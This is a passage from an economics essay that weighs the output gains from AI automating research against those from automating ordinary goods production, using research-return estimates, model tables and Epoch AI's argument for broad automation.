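| Long run | 25% | 12.7% | 45% |

With β at 1, the research boost overtakes the goods boost after about 85 years. With β at 3.1 it never does.

Both research columns also leave out the time between a discovery and its use. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers collected estimates of this delay in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022). Companies typically bring a product to market within one to five years of paying for the research, but academic research takes about 20 years to affect productivity in the relevant industry. Jones and Summers assume three years for product development, six for applied research and 20 for basic research, which averaged 6.5 years given the mix of research spending at the time.

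American R&D spending has since shifted slightly towards development, which made up 67 percent of the 2023 total in *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), a brief from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency. This shortens the average delay to about six years. With that delay, technology in use is only about 1 percent ahead of its old path ten years after the boost, whichever value of β is right.

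### Why the first decades look alike

The early response is small for a reason that applies beyond this example. Atkeson and Burstein (2011), in *Aggregate Implications of Innovation Policy*, start from what would happen if firms stopped innovating. If old innovations keep their value, productivity growth would fall to zero but not below it. All current research therefore contributes no more than the current growth rate, and with diminishing returns, 10 percent more research can add at most about a tenth of that rate. For a rich country with 1 percent productivity growth, this is 0.1 percentage points a year.

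The bound loosens if productivity would shrink without research, for example because products disappear when firms close and nobody else makes them. Research then has to replace those losses as well as produce growth, so it contributes more than the growth rate, and adding more research has a larger effect.

Atkeson, Burstein and Chatzikonstantinou (2018), in *Transitional Dynamics in Aggregate Models of Innovative Investment*, quantify both cases using data on how much new firms contribute to growth. They model a permanent 10 percent increase in research labour.

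| | β = 0.04, after 20 years | β = 0.04, after 100 years | β = 2.67, after 20 years | β = 2.67, after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New firms partly take over rivals' products | 2.2% | 9.8% | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| New firms only add products | 5.6% | 26% | 2.9% | 3.7% |

In the first row, a very large difference in β changes the 20-year gain by only half a percentage point. In the second, where product losses are permanent, the 20-year gains differ by a factor of two. So β has little effect over the first two decades only if old innovations mostly keep their value. In a third version, where research spreads over a growing number of products, the gain is between 0.5 and 1.1 percent at both horizons.

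Atkeson and colleagues also report half-lives of 110 and 287 years for the cases with a β of 2.67. These half-lives don't fit their own paths, most of which are complete within a century. The half-lives would fit if they were in months, which is about 9 and 24 years.

In the 2019 version of their earlier paper, Atkeson and Burstein conclude that research subsidies of a reasonable size could raise output only modestly over 20 years, though they might raise welfare substantially. The same reasoning applies to a one-time automation of research tasks, which raises research input much as a subsidy does.

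### A small sector with valuable tasks

Research is a small part of the economy. NCSES estimates that the United States spent $993 billion on research and development in 2024. Businesses funded research worth 2.54 percent of GDP and the federal government another 0.63 percent, with universities, states and charities adding a little more. Across the mostly rich member countries of the OECD, research and development spending was 2.7 percent of GDP in 2024, unchanged since 2020, according to the OECD's *Overall R&D growth stable, government R&D budgets decline and reorient towards defence* (2026). The European Union spent 2.1 percent, and Israel spent the most, at 6.8 percent. Worldwide spending may have reached $3.8 trillion.

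These totals depend on what companies decide to report. In the 2023 American survey, some companies removed spending that did not meet the official definition of research, which lowered the total noticeably.

Much research spending goes to equipment and materials rather than wages. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that Americans spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If labour receives 60 percent of income, wages for a fifth of the human tasks in goods production come to about 12 percent of GDP, and those for a fifth of the research tasks come to about 0.6 percent.

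Automating a research task therefore yields much more than automating a goods task. With β at 3.1, the research boost eventually raises output by half as much as the goods boost while automating a twentieth as much labour, so each dollar of wages automated yields about ten times as much. After ten years the ratio is below four, or below two if discoveries take six years to reach the market.

Estimates of the social return to research, which counts the benefits to everyone and not only to the company that pays, lead to a similar conclusion. Jones and Summers imagine that the United States does no research for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. Every later discovery arrives a year late, so income is one year's growth lower forever. With growth of 1.8 percent, a discount rate of 5 percent and research spending of 2.7 percent of GDP, the benefit per dollar is

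(0.018/0.05) / 0.027 = $13.3

The method accounts for failed projects, duplicated work and spillovers between firms without measuring them, because they already affect GDP. Its weakness is that it credits research with all growth in income per person. When Jones and Summers assume a 20-year delay before any benefit, the return falls to $4.9. When they treat all investment that raises capital per worker as a cost of innovation, it falls to $4. They find it hard to get below $4 and call $5 conservative.

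Automation adds research at the margin, where returns are lower than on average because extra researchers duplicate work and use up ideas. In the notation used here, Jones and Summers multiply the average return by

λ / [1 + (λ + β − 1) × g/ρ]

where g is now growth of income per person and ρ is the discount rate. Their marginal returns range from $3.7 to $11.4. But they set r at 0.9, by dividing income growth of 1.8 percent by growth in research effort of 2 percent. Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1 becomes about 1.9 when technology is measured by income per person, and with λ at 1 the marginal return is then $8, or about $6 after a six-year delay.

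Suppose machines do a fifth of a sector's tasks almost for free and the people they replace move to the sector's remaining tasks. Automating goods production is then worth about 12 percent of GDP a year. Automating research frees labour worth 0.6 percent of GDP, and at a social return of $3.7 to $11.4 per dollar, the additional research is worth 2 to 7 percent of GDP. The two would be equal at a social return of about $20 per dollar.

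### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research organisation Epoch AI argue that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work. They are responding to the heads of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who have stressed AI's contribution to science.

Their first argument is that research has historically explained about 20 percent of US labour productivity growth. Productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of that to privately funded research, and Erdil and Barnett attribute another 0.2 to public research, based on work by Fieldhouse and Mertens. Capital accumulation explains about half of the growth, and better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how explain much of the rest.

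The 20 percent figure probably understates what research contributes in the long run, because better technology leads to more investment, which makes some capital accumulation a result of research. With α at 0.4, technology growth of 0.4 points eventually produces income growth of 0.67 points, which is still only about 35 percent of the total. Entering 0.4 points in Jones and Summers's formula lowers the return from $13.3 to about $3 per dollar.

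Erdil and Barnett's second argument compares elasticities. Output rises by about 0.6 percent when labour rises by 1 percent, which they believe is roughly five times the effect of 1 percent more research. Even if research drove all technological progress, as Bloom and colleagues assume, the research elasticity would be about 0.3, half of labour's. In the Cobb-Douglas case, this comparison between r and labour's share in goods determines which sector's automation adds more to growth. Ekerdt and Wu's correction for falling researcher ability would close the gap between the two elasticities.

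The elasticities are for whole sectors. Automating research has one fifth the effect of automating goods production, but research accounts for one twentieth as much in wages, so a dollar of automated research labour is still worth four dollars of other automated labour. In the LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a co-author explained that the thesis is about totals and that technological progress still matters, because roads, tools and ordinary workers also help to develop and spread new technology.

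Erdil and Barnett also expect companies to sell AI mainly for work other than research, because a firm that pays for research captures only a small part of the benefit. Jones and Summers start from the same gap between private and social returns and conclude that governments should support research more. This recommendation is compatible with Erdil and Barnett's prediction.

A commenter on *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a response posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than its effect on GDP. Jones and Summers's figures support this. The economist William Nordhaus, whom they cite, estimated that the yearly gains from longer life exceeded the measured growth of consumption. Including such gains raises their estimate of the average return from $13.3 to between $16 and $32, depending on how much of people's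 well-being comes from health. The upper part of that range is above the break-even of $20, but they call these estimates especially speculative, and the marginal return would be lower.

The forum post accepts much of the economic argument but disputes the order of events. It predicts that AI companies will automate their own research early, because their researchers are expensive, the work is lightly regulated, and the companies have the expertise and the training data. Mistakes also do less harm in research than in surgery, since one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. The post adds that countries may value automated research on chips, weapons and cyber defence for the power it brings, even if other automation adds more to GDP. It also criticizes Erdil and Barnett for leaving out the feedback from better chips, which can change the result if it is as strong as Davidson and colleagues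 estimate.

Another commenter on LessWrong argued that a company paying an AI researcher to automate one narrow task gives up the chance to have that person help build artificial researchers, which could automate thousands of tasks. This opportunity cost is a reason to automate research first, but only if artificial researchers are within reach.

Erdil and Barnett agree that fully automating research would be highly valuable and would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. They doubt it could happen before AI has transformed much of the rest of the economy.

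### Would the shares be equal?

That doubt rests on the tasks that researchers do. Erdil and Barnett reviewed 14 tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, a US database of occupations, and judged that six require only abstract reasoning. Weighted by O*NET's importance ratings, those six make up about 40 percent of the job. Only one is among the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Three of the six are teaching or advising, so abstract reasoning alone covers an even smaller share of the research itself.

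Some of these judgements are debatable. Erdil and Barnett classify planning and directing studies as requiring more than abstract reasoning, although much of the planning is abstract reasoning. They also count skilled computer use and long projects as barriers, but AI agents have advanced quickly on both, as METR's tests of increasingly long tasks show. Physical work remains the harder barrier, and it affects biology laboratories far more than software teams.

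The share of this research done by AI is much harder to establish than the amount spent on it. NCSES figures divide research by type, performer and funder, but do not separate human work from machine work. Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its own work cover only AI research at one company, so they are a poor guide to chemistry or medicine.

Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI could profitably take over about 5 percent of tasks across the whole economy within ten years, and Aghion and Bunel's imply 30 percent, though both figures are forecasts. Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation in American business has advanced by 1.7 percent a year in the past. At that pace, automating a fifth of human tasks would take about 13 years.

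None of this evidence suggests that the two shares will be equal. The table gives the share of research tasks that would have to be automated to raise output as much as automating a fifth of goods tasks, calculated from the transition formula. As before, this assumes that capital on the research side keeps up immediately and that discoveries are used without delay.

| Horizon | β = 3.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
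| 10 years | 59% | 54% |
| 30 years | 44% | 34% |
| Long run | 34% | 13% |

For research automation to match goods automation within a decade, machines would have to take over more than half of research while doing only a fifth of other work, whatever the value of β. Software research might be automated that far ahead of other work, since it happens almost entirely on computers. Medical science is unlikely to be while people still have to prepare the samples. If robots learn to do that, they can probably do much of the work in factories and warehouses too.
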